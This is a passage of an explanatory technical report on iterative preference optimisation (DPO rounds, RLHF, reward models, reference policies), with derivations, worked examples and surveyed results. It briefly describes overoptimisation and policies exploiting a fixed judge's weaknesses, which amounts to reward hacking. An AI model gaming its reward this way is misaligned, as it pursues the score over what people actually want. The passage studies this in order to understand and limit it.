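# Iterative preference optimisation with a fixed reward estimate, and the role of exploration in RLHF

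## Background: learning from comparisons, with and without a separate reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of which of its responses are better. It suits tasks where nobody can write a formula for success, such as giving a clear explanation or a kind reply. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the basic method into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons of responses and fit a reward model to them, which is a second network that scores the quality of any response. Finally, they use a reinforcement learning algorithm to train the language model to produce responses with high scores.

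In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons to train agents in Atari games. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the same idea to text, using a version of GPT-2. OpenAI's InstructGPT and ChatGPT, both from 2022, made the method standard. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to pursue the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. This method, DPO, spread through openly released models from the autumn of 2023. Training on preferences is now one of several stages after pretraining, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

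### From comparisons to a reward estimate

Ziegler and colleagues asked people to compare texts because, in early trials, people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores to single texts. Experiments on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as absolute scores. In *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert adds that picking the better of two answers is far easier than writing a good one.

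A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a person, or a stand-in for a person, judged better. Labels are noisy, so a model of preferences has to be probabilistic. When Ziegler and colleagues labelled some of their own data by choosing the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

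The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response y has a hidden reward r(y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the gap between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

A gap of 0 gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent and a gap of 2 gives 88 per cent. (The reward also depends on the prompt x, so the full notation is r(x, y), but the shorter form is enough when discussing a single prompt.) Because only gaps matter, adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged, which will be useful below.

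The model also simplifies preferences considerably. It cannot represent a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert points out that real preferences can be cyclic in this way, that they drift and depend on framing, and that a single number has to represent helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and much else. The mathematics that follows relies on this simplification.

Fitting the reward is a matter of maximum likelihood: choose the function r under which the observed labels are most probable. If y_w is the response that won a comparison and y_l the one that lost, this means minimising

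L(r) = − average of log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l))

over all labelled pairs. Suppose 1,000 people compare B with A and 731 of them choose B. The best-fitting gap is then log(731/269), or 1.00. With a neural network in place of a table of numbers, the fit also extends to responses that nobody has labelled. Ziegler and colleagues built theirs by putting a new final layer with a single output on the pretrained language model. They went through the labels only once, to avoid overfitting, and rescaled the outputs to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which settles the constant that the labels leave open. About 5,000 comparisons were enough for a task such as making a story's continuation more cheerful; for summarisation they collected up to 60,000.

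The fitted function is called a reward estimate, and the number it assigns to a response is called a score. A developer can query unlimited scores, but they add no information about what people want, because every score comes from labels that people have already given.

### The objective, and what the penalty is for

The language model, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, is the policy, π for short. Reinforcement learning usually deals with long chains of actions, each of which changes the situation for the next. The standard RLHF set-up is simpler, as Lambert explains: the whole response counts as one action and receives one score, and the episode ends there. The aim is to maximise

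J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average score of responses sampled from π. The second is a penalty on distance from the reference policy π_ref, usually the instruction-tuned model that training started from. It measures distance by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts weight on responses that are rare under the reference. The coefficient β sets the price of that distance. A small β lets the policy move far from the reference; a large one holds it close.

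Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without the KL penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring response. This problem would remain even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and the search reached every possible text.

Ziegler and colleagues also had a practical reason for the KL penalty. Their first labels were for responses from the original model, and a reward estimate becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from such responses. If the policy moves too far, the estimated reward rises while the true reward falls, which is known as overoptimisation. In their style tasks, the penalty also helped define the task, because people judged only the style while the KL term kept the text coherent and on topic. They set β to 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts and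 0.1 for summaries of news articles. For the style tasks, they adjusted β during training to keep the divergence near a chosen value.

### The best policy in closed form

The objective has an exact solution, and finding it takes a few lines of algebra. First put both terms under one sum:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y) [log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β].

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), it can go inside the other logarithm, which becomes log(π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))). The new denominator is almost a policy, except that its values do not add up to 1. Dividing by their sum repairs this. Define

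Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) and π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The expression in square brackets is now log(π(y)/π\*(y)) − log Z, and the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are the same. The maximum is therefore at π = π\*, which is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r(y)/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Rafailov and colleagues give the full derivation, but the formula is older, and Ziegler and colleagues had already used it in 2019. Korbak and colleagues interpret it as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence and π\* as the posterior.

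A small example, which later sections take up again, shows the formula at work. One prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy nearly always gives A, sometimes B and hardly ever C, while the reward estimate ranks them the other way round. With β = 1 the calculation is:

| Response | π_ref | r | exp(r/β) | π_ref × exp(r/β) | π\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.9000 | 0.9000 / 1.1765 = 0.765 |
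| B | 0.099 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.2691 | 0.2691 / 1.1765 = 0.229 |
| C | 0.001 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.0074 | 0.0074 / 1.1765 = 0.006 |
| Sum | 1.000 | | | Z = 1.1765 | 1.000 |

C has the highest reward but still ends up with less than one per cent of the probability, because its share grows only about sixfold from 0.001 under the reference. Putting all the probability on C would give a reward of 2 and a penalty of log(1/0.001), which is 6.91, for a total of −4.91. Staying at the reference gives a total of 0.10, and π\* gives β log Z, or 0.16, which is the highest possible total.

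The normalising constant drops out of any comparison between two responses:

π\*(y₁) / π\*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

Under the reference policy, the odds of A over C are 900 to 1. The reward gap of 2 divides those odds by exp(2), about 7.4, leaving 122 to 1. A smaller β magnifies the gap. In this example, C becomes the most probable response once β falls below about 0.22.

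### Approaching the optimum by sampling

Three responses fit in a table, but a language model has far too many possible responses to list. Ziegler and colleagues used 24-token continuations in their style tasks, and with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the number of possible continuations of that length has 113 digits. Nobody can compute Z by summing over that many continuations, or sample exactly from π\*. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) gives this as the reason for methods that approximate the optimum by training a network.

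The standard method of this kind is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It samples responses from the current policy and computes each one's score minus β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). It then raises the probability of responses that do better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. PPO takes several update steps on each batch before sampling again, using a clipped objective that removes the incentive to move probabilities far from their values at sampling time.

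Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) developed PPO on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. For language models, PPO only approximates the optimal policy, and Ziegler and colleagues measured the gap in a test where they knew the true reward. They estimated the optimum by drawing many continuations from the reference policy and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After two million training samples, PPO was still well short of that optimum at a given KL divergence, but longer training closed most of the gap.

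### DPO: the same objective without a separate reward model

Rafailov and colleagues ran the closed-form solution backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π\*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

Any reward is thus readable from its own optimal policy, apart from the term with Z, which nobody can compute. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Z is a sum over all responses to the prompt, so it has the same value whichever response stands on the left. Subtract r(y₂) from r(y₁) and β log Z appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus:

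P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β log(π\*(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − β log(π\*(y₂)/π_ref(y₂))).

No reward function is left in the formula. Put a trainable policy π in the place of π\*, apply maximum likelihood as before, and the result is the DPO loss:

L_DPO(π) = − average of log σ(β log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))).

This is the loss for fitting a reward estimate, with the policy's implicit reward, β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), in place of r(y). In the running example, the implicit rewards of π\* are −0.16 for A, 0.84 for B and 1.84 for C. Each is lower than the original reward by β log Z, which is 0.16, so the gaps of 1 are unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this substitution loses no generality as long as the reference gives each response a probability above zero. Two rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy,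 and each family of such rewards includes the implicit reward of some policy.

Training starts with the policy equal to the reference, so all implicit rewards are zero and every predicted preference is 50 per cent. Each update raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, and the step is larger the more the implicit rewards favour the loser. The loss depends only on the relative probability. Lambert reports in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that in practice both probabilities often fall, with the loser's falling further.

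Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, dispute that the two methods share an objective. They argue that the derivation implicitly assumes the optimal policy gives the preferred response the higher probability, and that DPO and RLHF differ where this assumption fails. It fails in the running example, where π\* ranks all three responses in the reverse order of their rewards. They are right that a policy can lower the DPO loss and still favour the rejected response, as when the odds of A over C fall from 900 to 1 to 122 to 1. But the substitution above does not assume that either response is more probable. With plentiful labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model, on pairs that link all three responses, the DPO loss is lowest at the same 122 to 1 that is optimal under RLHF. The reversed order comes from the objective the two methods share, with this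 β and this reference policy.

Scarce labels are a more serious problem. If every label on a pair points the same way, the loss keeps falling as the implicit-reward gap widens, so no finite gap minimises it. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Fisch and colleagues that found implicit rewards growing towards infinity in this way. Coverage, meaning how well the sampled responses represent those the target policy would give, also matters. In the example, about one in 500 pairs drawn from the reference policy includes C.

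The first results favoured DPO. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues, working with models of up to 6 billion parameters, had GPT-4 compare machine-written summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones. DPO's summaries won about 61 per cent of the time and PPO's 57 per cent. Later comparisons that Lambert surveys put DPO slightly behind. One suspected reason is that PPO keeps sampling from the policy as it changes, whereas DPO in its original form learns from a fixed set of pairs, often written by an earlier model or a different one.

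An obvious remedy is to run DPO in rounds, each time sampling new responses from the trained policy, ranking them, and training again. The ranking can come from the old reward estimate, which requires no new human labels, or from a new estimate fitted to fresh labels on the new responses. Ziegler and colleagues recommended something similar to the second option in 2019, alternating between collecting a batch of labels and training against a frozen reward model. Starting from the policy with probabilities 0.765, 0.229 and 0.006, what does another round change under each kind of estimate?

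## What it means to reuse one reward estimate across rounds

A second round starts from different responses. In the running example, the reference policy gives C once in 1,000 samples, and the policy after one ideal round gives it about six times in 1,000. If a developer samples 16 responses to the prompt, the chance of seeing C at least once rises from 1.6 to 9.6 per cent.

With a fixed reward estimate, C scores 2 in both rounds, as it did before anyone sampled it. With a refreshed estimate, people would first compare some of the new responses. If they liked C less than the earlier labels suggested, its score would fall before the policy trained on it.

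### The procedure

Rounds with a fixed estimate need a starting policy, a set of prompts and a collection of preference labels. The steps are:

1. Fit a reward estimate r to the labels.
2. Sample K responses to each prompt from the current policy.
3. Score all the responses with r.
4. For each prompt, take the highest-scoring response as the winner y_w and the lowest-scoring one as the loser y_l. Skip the prompt if all its scores are equal.
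5. Train the policy on these pairs with the DPO loss.
6. Go back to step 2 with the new policy. After the last round, keep the policy that does best on held-out prompts.

Step 1 happens only once, and the reward estimate and the labels used to train it stay the same throughout. The responses change in every round because the policy does, and some developers also add new prompts. The reference policy in the DPO loss can stay fixed or be updated to the latest policy, and this choice affects the final policy. Developers call this iterative DPO, but they also use that name when people or other models label new pairs in every round.

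Step 4 discards much of what step 3 computes. With K = 16, fourteen responses per prompt are not used in training. The size of the score gap is also lost. B should beat A in 73 per cent of comparisons, but the best-against-worst rule always labels B the winner. With such one-sided labels, the DPO loss has no finite minimum, so how far the policy moves depends partly on the length of training. Choosing y₁ as the winner with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), and y₂ otherwise, would preserve the information in the gap. Most developers still use the best-against-worst rule. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, give simplicity and stability as their reasons.

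### Frozen reward models

The most direct way to obtain the scores is to fit a separate reward model and freeze it. *Some things are more CRINGE than others* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced iterative DPO in this form as a comparison for its own pairwise Cringe loss. For each token of a losing response, the Cringe loss takes a likely alternative from the model's own predictions and trains the model to prefer it. The penalty on the losing response fades once the winner is sufficiently more probable than the loser.

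Xu and colleagues first trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 human comparisons. The trained model then wrote four responses to each of 20,000 further prompts, and a reward model that other researchers had fitted to human preferences picked the best and worst of each four. Xu and colleagues then started again from the instruction-tuned model and trained it on the human comparisons and the new pairs together. They count this as two iterations, but in this report's terms it is a first DPO fit followed by one round.

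They tested on AlpacaFarm, where a language model compares responses to 805 prompts with those of an older OpenAI model. The extra round raised DPO's win rate from 50.2 to 53.6 per cent and pairwise Cringe's from 52.0 to 54.7. PPO reached 48.5. Both losses benefited, so the gain does not depend on the details of DPO. But some of it may come from the 20,000 additional prompts, which the first fit did not include.

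In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) published a recipe for applying the procedure to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Their theory assumes that a stand-in for human raters labels new pairs in every round. In their experiments, they used a frozen reward model for this because open-source developers can rarely afford human labels on that scale. They trained the reward model in one pass over a broad mixture of public preference datasets.

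Three rounds followed, each with 20,000 prompts. Dong and colleagues sampled half of the responses at a temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7, where a lower temperature favours more probable words. They paired the best response with the worst, partly as a form of exploration. They report 8 responses per prompt in one place and 16 in another. With 16, the reward model produced 960,000 scores over the three rounds, with no new human judgements. β was 0.1, and the reference policy remained the instruction-tuned model.

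In principle, each round trains afresh on the pairs from all earlier rounds. Dong and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, which halved the training time with no visible loss of quality.

AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo to judge a model's responses against GPT-4 Turbo's own. The length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's bias towards long responses, was 10.2 per cent for the instruction-tuned model, 22.5 after ordinary offline DPO and 31.3 after the three rounds. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions, the figures were 5.6, 22.4 and 29.1. Scores on academic tests changed much less. Accuracy on school maths problems was 79.8 per cent after offline DPO and 80.7 after the three rounds, while the truthfulness score fell from 61.8 to 60.4.

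The rounds clearly helped here, but the comparison does not show why. Offline DPO learns from pairs collected and labelled beforehand, whereas the iterated model learned from fresh responses that the reward model ranked. The gain of almost nine points on AlpacaEval 2 therefore combines the effects of new responses and a different source of preference labels. Win rates are also an incomplete measure. Dong and colleagues could reach 44.8 on the same benchmark, but only with a marked drop on the academic tests, so they presented the more balanced model. iLR-DPO, another 2024 method, also ranks responses with a frozen reward model and adds a length penalty.

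### The implicit reward of a first DPO fit

A model trained with DPO already provides a reward estimate, called its implicit reward. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced DICE, a method that uses this reward to rank the model's own responses. They started with two models that other developers had trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, a public collection of preference labels. In each of two rounds, they sampled 16 responses per prompt, scored each by its implicit reward minus a length penalty, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. They also mixed in some of the original labelled pairs.

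For comparison, they gave the same models two further rounds of DPO on the old pairs alone. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were:

| Starting model | At the start | Old pairs, round 1 | Old pairs, round 2 | DICE, round 1 | DICE, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 12.7 | 13.4 | 5.0 | 19.0 | 20.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.2 | 20.2 | 21.0 | 25.1 | 27.6 |

More training on the old responses helped one model a little and badly damaged the other, so repetition alone cannot explain DICE's gains. The absolute AlpacaEval 2 scores are probably somewhat inflated, because Chen and colleagues tuned β for every method on that benchmark. But scores also rose substantially on Arena-Hard, for which they used a different judge, from 10.2 to 18.5 for Zephyr and from 22.3 to 39.1 for Llama.

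The implicit reward also did well at judging the model's own responses. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare 500 pairs of responses that Zephyr wrote in the first round. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 70 per cent of the pairs. A separate reward model that they fitted to the same original labels agreed on 62 per cent, and one that other developers fitted to 555,000 labels agreed on 66 per cent.

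Strictly speaking, DICE uses a fixed estimate only in its first round. In the second, Chen and colleagues recompute the implicit reward from the two latest policies, so the log-ratio compares the policy after round 1 with the policy before it. If a round reproduced the Bradley-Terry probabilities exactly, the implicit rewards would keep the gaps between the original scores, and the next round would use the same estimate. In practice, best-against-worst pairs exaggerate the gaps, training stops after a few hundred steps and the old labels also influence the policy, so the estimate changes between rounds even without new labels. Chen and colleagues saw no continued improvement beyond three rounds.

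### AI judges, fixed and changing

A language model can also rank responses by following written instructions. If the developer wants to satisfy people's preferences and the model never changes, its rankings are scores from a fixed reward estimate, which has its own errors. Each ranking is instead a new preference label if the model stands in for people and the developer treats its preferences as the target.

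*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of how to choose pairs for DPO, uses one language model to label pairs from the current policy throughout training. DPO learns directly from these labels, so there is no reward estimate to reuse across rounds. A separate language model evaluates the outcome.

Methods whose judge changes between rounds are harder to classify. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used the model being trained as its own judge. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading responses, filtered for agreement with human rankings. For each new prompt, the model wrote four responses and graded each one three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The responses with the highest and lowest average grades formed a pair. Training with DPO on 3,964 of these pairs produced a second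 model, which wrote and graded the responses for the next round's 6,942 pairs.

The win rate on AlpacaEval 2, without length control, rose from 9.9 to 15.4 and then 20.4 per cent. The judge's agreement with human rankings also rose, from 78.7 to 80.4 and then 81.7 per cent. This gain was small compared with that from the grading examples, which had raised agreement from 65.1 to 78.7 per cent before the first DPO round. Yuan and colleagues found little or no improvement in mathematics and logical reasoning, and concluded that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

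This estimate changes between rounds, since the judge changes whenever the policy does, but no new human judgement corrects it. The judge improved slightly in this experiment, but the procedure does not guarantee that. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simplified version in which the reward for a response is its log-probability under the current policy, which is also the reference. Inserting this reward into the closed-form solution gives a new policy proportional to π(y) raised to the power 1 + 1/β. With β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. In the running example, the reference policy's probabilities of 0.900 for A, 0.099 for B and 0.001 for C would become 0.988, 0.012 and about 0.000001. A would gain probability even though it has the lowest score under the original estimate. Such rounds make the policy's most probable responses more probable, which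 is useful only if those responses tend to be good.

A fixed judge has drawbacks too. Its feedback stops improving and the policy learns to exploit its weaknesses, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). The survey describes a remedy called Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also judges its own judgements and trains on the results. This updates the judge, but again without information from outside the loop.

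Some methods rank responses using both a fixed reward estimate and a judge that changes. *Reasoning-Guided Exploration for Online DPO* (2026) has the model grade its own reasoning against a rubric, while an established reward model, the only fixed part of the ranking, scores the response for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness.

Chen and colleagues directly compared a prompted judge with the implicit reward used in DICE. In the same set-up, they had each model grade its own responses from 0 to 5. After two rounds of training with these grades, Zephyr reached a length-controlled win rate of 14.1 per cent and Llama 21.8 per cent, well below the 20.7 and 27.6 per cent they reached with DICE. The researchers suspect that such coarse grades cannot separate responses that are all fairly good.

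### Exact answer checkers

For problems with a known answer, a short program can score each response 1 if its final answer matches and 0 if it doesn't. Such a checker is the limiting case of a fixed reward estimate. It has almost no estimation error because it isn't fitted to a limited set of labels, and it works as well on responses from the tenth round as on those from the first.

A few sources of error remain. The program has to recognise 2/4, 0.5 and 1/2 as the same number, and Lanchantin and colleagues used a dedicated toolkit for this. They also left out multiple-choice questions, which a model can answer correctly without any useful reasoning. A program that checks only the final answer will also reward a wrong argument that happens to reach the correct answer.

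With such a checker, pairing the best response with the worst means pairing a correct response with an incorrect one, and many responses tie for best or worst. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan et al., 2024) applied the idea to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In each of four rounds, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model wrote 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 problems. Pang and colleagues formed ten pairs per problem, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. If the model had found no correct solution, they used the human-written one from the dataset. Each new round used the latest policy as its reference.

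They also added a term to the loss that directly raises the probability of the winning solution. Training on the same first-round pairs gave an accuracy of 73.1 per cent with the term and 61.8 per cent without it. Over the four rounds, accuracy rose from 55.6 per cent to 73.1, 78.0, 81.1 and 81.6.

Pang and colleagues also tested whether the later rounds helped only because they supplied more data. Doubling the number of pairs in a single round gave 74.8 per cent, compared with 78.0 per cent after two rounds, so solutions from the updated policy helped more than extra solutions from the old one.

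The gains nevertheless shrank from 17.5 percentage points in the first round to half a point in the fourth. Errors in the reward are very unlikely to be the cause, because a checker makes so few. Pang and colleagues attribute the decline to the fixed set of prompts. Improvement can therefore run out even when the reward estimate is nearly perfect.

Interest in checkers grew in early 2025, after DeepSeek trained its R1 models with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) tried iterative DPO as an alternative in their Online-DPO-R1 project. They started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model and ranked responses by rule instead of with a neural reward model.

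DPO-VP, another 2025 model that learned from checked answers in rounds of DPO, averaged 48.2 per cent on five maths benchmarks. In the same comparison, the iterative DPO model from Online-DPO-R1 averaged 47.0, and models trained with reinforcement learning averaged more, up to 48.8. DPO-VP thus performed about as well as those models with much less computation. But on the page for RLHFlow's *Qwen2.5 7B DPO*, the group behind Online-DPO-R1 also lists a stronger model, trained with PPO, whose scores on five maths benchmarks average 51.8.

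### Old labels in new rounds

Xu et al. and Chen et al. both trained on old preference labels alongside the newly ranked pairs. The old labels therefore influence the policy both directly and through the reward estimate. They do not refresh the estimate, because they concern old responses and the estimate already takes them into account.

The direct influence of the old pairs matters when the recorded human judgements and the reward estimate disagree. Because the estimate has to generalise from thousands of comparisons, it can score a pair the opposite way from the people who judged it. Training on that pair then pushes the policy back towards their judgement. Chen and colleagues included old pairs for a similar reason: a model that learns only from its own rankings may keep reinforcing its mistakes and lose what the first labels taught it.

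In their experiments the benefit was slight at first. After one round, Zephyr's length-controlled win rate was 18.9 per cent without old pairs and 19.0 per cent when old pairs made up half of the data. In two-round runs with five different proportions of old pairs, half worked best. Old labels cannot correct the estimate's scores for kinds of response that did not exist when people gave those labels. To correct those scores, someone would have to judge responses from the current policy, and if the developer refitted the estimate on those judgements, it would no longer be fixed.

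### Rounds and online reinforcement learning since 2025

By 2025, much of the work on reasoning had moved from DPO to online reinforcement learning, in which the policy generates new responses throughout training. *Exploring the Potential of Offline RL for Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes PPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) as the predominant methods in academic and open-source research. GRPO, which DeepSeek used for R1, samples a group of responses to each prompt, then raises the probability of those that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest.

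Lanchantin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, compared offline DPO, DPO in rounds and fully online training. They treated the three as points on one scale, defined by how many updates the model gets before the developer replaces the copy that writes the responses. That copy never changes in offline training and changes after every update in online training. All runs started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and used a frozen scorer, which was an answer checker for maths problems and an off-the-shelf reward model for ordinary user requests.

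| Training method | Updates between copies | MATH500 accuracy (%) | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, length-controlled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | copy never changes | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | 78.7 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 75.2 |

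On maths, all the methods that used new responses scored within two points of one another, with standard errors of more than one point, and all beat offline DPO. On user requests, the gap to offline DPO was much larger. Online DPO beat GRPO on AlpacaEval 2, but GRPO led by 54.3 to 50.4 on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge. Less frequent changes sometimes gave worse results. An interval of 10 updates scored only 43.0 on the same Arena-Hard test, and an interval of 100 was too unstable to use on user requests. These intervals are shorter than many of the rounds described above, in which the model trains on a whole dataset before writing new responses.

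Switching from DPO rounds to PPO or GRPO need not change the reward estimate, because online methods also usually run against a frozen reward model or checker, though they query it more often. Developers using either method can separately decide whether to refresh the estimate.

Researchers still use DPO in rounds. *BEACON* (2025) proposed a rule for deciding when to stop sampling and tested it in iterative DPO with a frozen reward model. For each prompt, the policy generated either 16 responses or an adaptive number between 3 and 16. *SAEExplainer* (2026) used two rounds of DPO to train a model that explains features found inside other neural networks. The model from the first round served as the reference for the second.

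One reason to train in rounds is that it uses computing resources efficiently. Lanchantin and colleagues note that while the copy of the model that generates responses stays the same, many machines can generate and score responses in parallel without waiting for the next update. DPO also uses less memory than GRPO because each training step needs only two responses per prompt rather than a whole group.

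## What repeated rounds converge to

Dong and colleagues kept the original reference policy in every round, while Pang and colleagues moved the reference to the latest policy each time. With a fixed reward estimate, keeping the original reference gives every round the same target, while moving it puts each new target farther from the original policy than the last.

### Fixed and moving references

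Suppose that each round is exact, meaning that it finds the best policy for its objective. Write π_0 for the original reference and π_k for the policy after k rounds. If the reference stays at π_0, the closed-form solution gives

π_{k+1}(y) ∝ π_0(y) exp(r(y)/β).

The right-hand side does not depend on k, so the first exact round reaches π\* and every later round returns the same policy. New responses do not change this. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) note in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that, under the Bradley-Terry model, the optimum of some preference objectives does not depend on which policy wrote the responses, and that this holds for DPO as long as the pairs link all the responses. The starting weights make no difference either. In the running example, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.765, 0.229 and 0.006 after one round and after a hundred. Further rounds with a fixed reference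 can help only because real rounds are inexact, for instance when the first batch of responses hardly ever includes C.

If the latest policy becomes the reference, the recursion is

π_{k+1}(y) ∝ π_k(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Each round multiplies by exp(r(y)/β) once more, so after K rounds

π_K(y) ∝ π_0(y) exp(K r(y)/β).

This is the policy that a single round would give with a penalty of β/K. The penalty limits how far each round moves the policy, but not how far the policy moves in total. With β = 1, the example develops as follows:

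| Rounds | A | B | C | Average score | KL from π_0 | J, measured from π_0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.765 | 0.229 | 0.006 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.534 | 0.434 | 0.032 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.273 | 0.604 | 0.123 | 0.85 | 1.36 | −0.51 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.391 | 0.586 | 1.56 | 4.18 | −2.62 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.996 | 2.00 | 6.86 | −4.86 |

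B gains probability at first and then loses it to C, which becomes the most probable response in round 5. This matches the earlier finding that C becomes the most probable once β falls below about 0.22, because five rounds at β = 1 are equivalent to one round at β = 0.2.

The average score rises in every round, but the original objective J (last column), with its penalty still measured from π_0, peaks after the first. After two rounds with a moving reference, J is already lower than with no training at all. Each round maximises its own objective exactly, but together the rounds maximise an objective with a smaller penalty, which the developer may or may not have intended. Whether C should get 99.6 per cent of the probability also depends on whether its score is right, which is covered in the section on errors in the reward estimate.

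In the limit, all the probability goes to the highest-scoring responses, and any that tie for first place keep their original proportions. A moving reference is therefore much less drastic with an exact answer checker, which scores all correct solutions equally. The limit is then the original policy restricted to correct solutions. A neural reward model rarely gives two texts exactly the same score, so the limit is usually a single response to each prompt.

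### A reference that moves part of the way

Developers can also mix the two policies. Chen, He and colleagues study a reference proportional to π_k^a π_0^(1−a), where a is the weight on the latest policy. With fixed scores, exact rounds then settle at

π(y) ∝ π_0(y) exp(r(y) / ((1 − a)β)).

After k rounds, the policy is proportional to π_0 exp(h_k r/β). The next round multiplies h_k by a and adds 1, so h_{k+1} = a h_k + 1, which tends to 1/(1 − a). With a = 0.5, the rounds converge to the same policy as two rounds with a fully moving reference, and with a = 0.9, to the same policy as ten. Mixing in the original reference therefore makes the rounds converge, but the limiting policy may still be far from π_0.

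Chen, He and colleagues prove related results for identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that rewards a response for its chance of beating a response drawn from the sampling distribution. Their theorem covers preferences with a consistent order, in which a better response also beats each rival at least as often as a worse one does. If the reference moves fully, the policy's entropy, a measure of its variety, falls every round after some point and tends to zero. If the reference moves partly, the policy does not collapse completely, but it can come arbitrarily close as the penalty shrinks or a approaches 1.

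They then ran the recursion for 3,000 rounds on each of 4,924 sets of four responses, with preferences built from human ratings. Entropy fell almost to zero when they gave the latest policy a large weight in the reference or made the updates more aggressive. These policies had only four possible responses, so the results are weak evidence of how quickly a language model would collapse. The researchers also found that policies can oscillate forever when preferences form a cycle. Exact rounds on a fixed reward estimate cannot oscillate this way, because numerical scores always rank the responses.

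An experiment on real language models shows a similar contrast between fixed and moving references. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave a small Qwen model a trait such as superstitious optimism, then ran repeated cycles of DPO in which the latest model's response was always the winner and the initial model's the loser. When each cycle continued from the previous model and used it as the reference, the trait usually grew or held steady, and in some runs it became extreme. When each cycle restarted from the initial model, the trait mostly did not grow. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and the growth stopped after the second cycle.

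The comparison changes the starting weights and the reference together, so it cannot separate their effects. It also does not use a reward estimate to rank the pairs. As the trait strengthened, the models at first spread their probability over more continuations. Variety fell in the runs where the text lost much of its coherence. A language model can therefore drift a long way in one direction without collapsing to a single response.

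### How labels preserve or lose the reward's scale

The formulas above assume that a round reproduces the score gaps. Whether DPO does so depends on how the developer turns scores into winners and losers.

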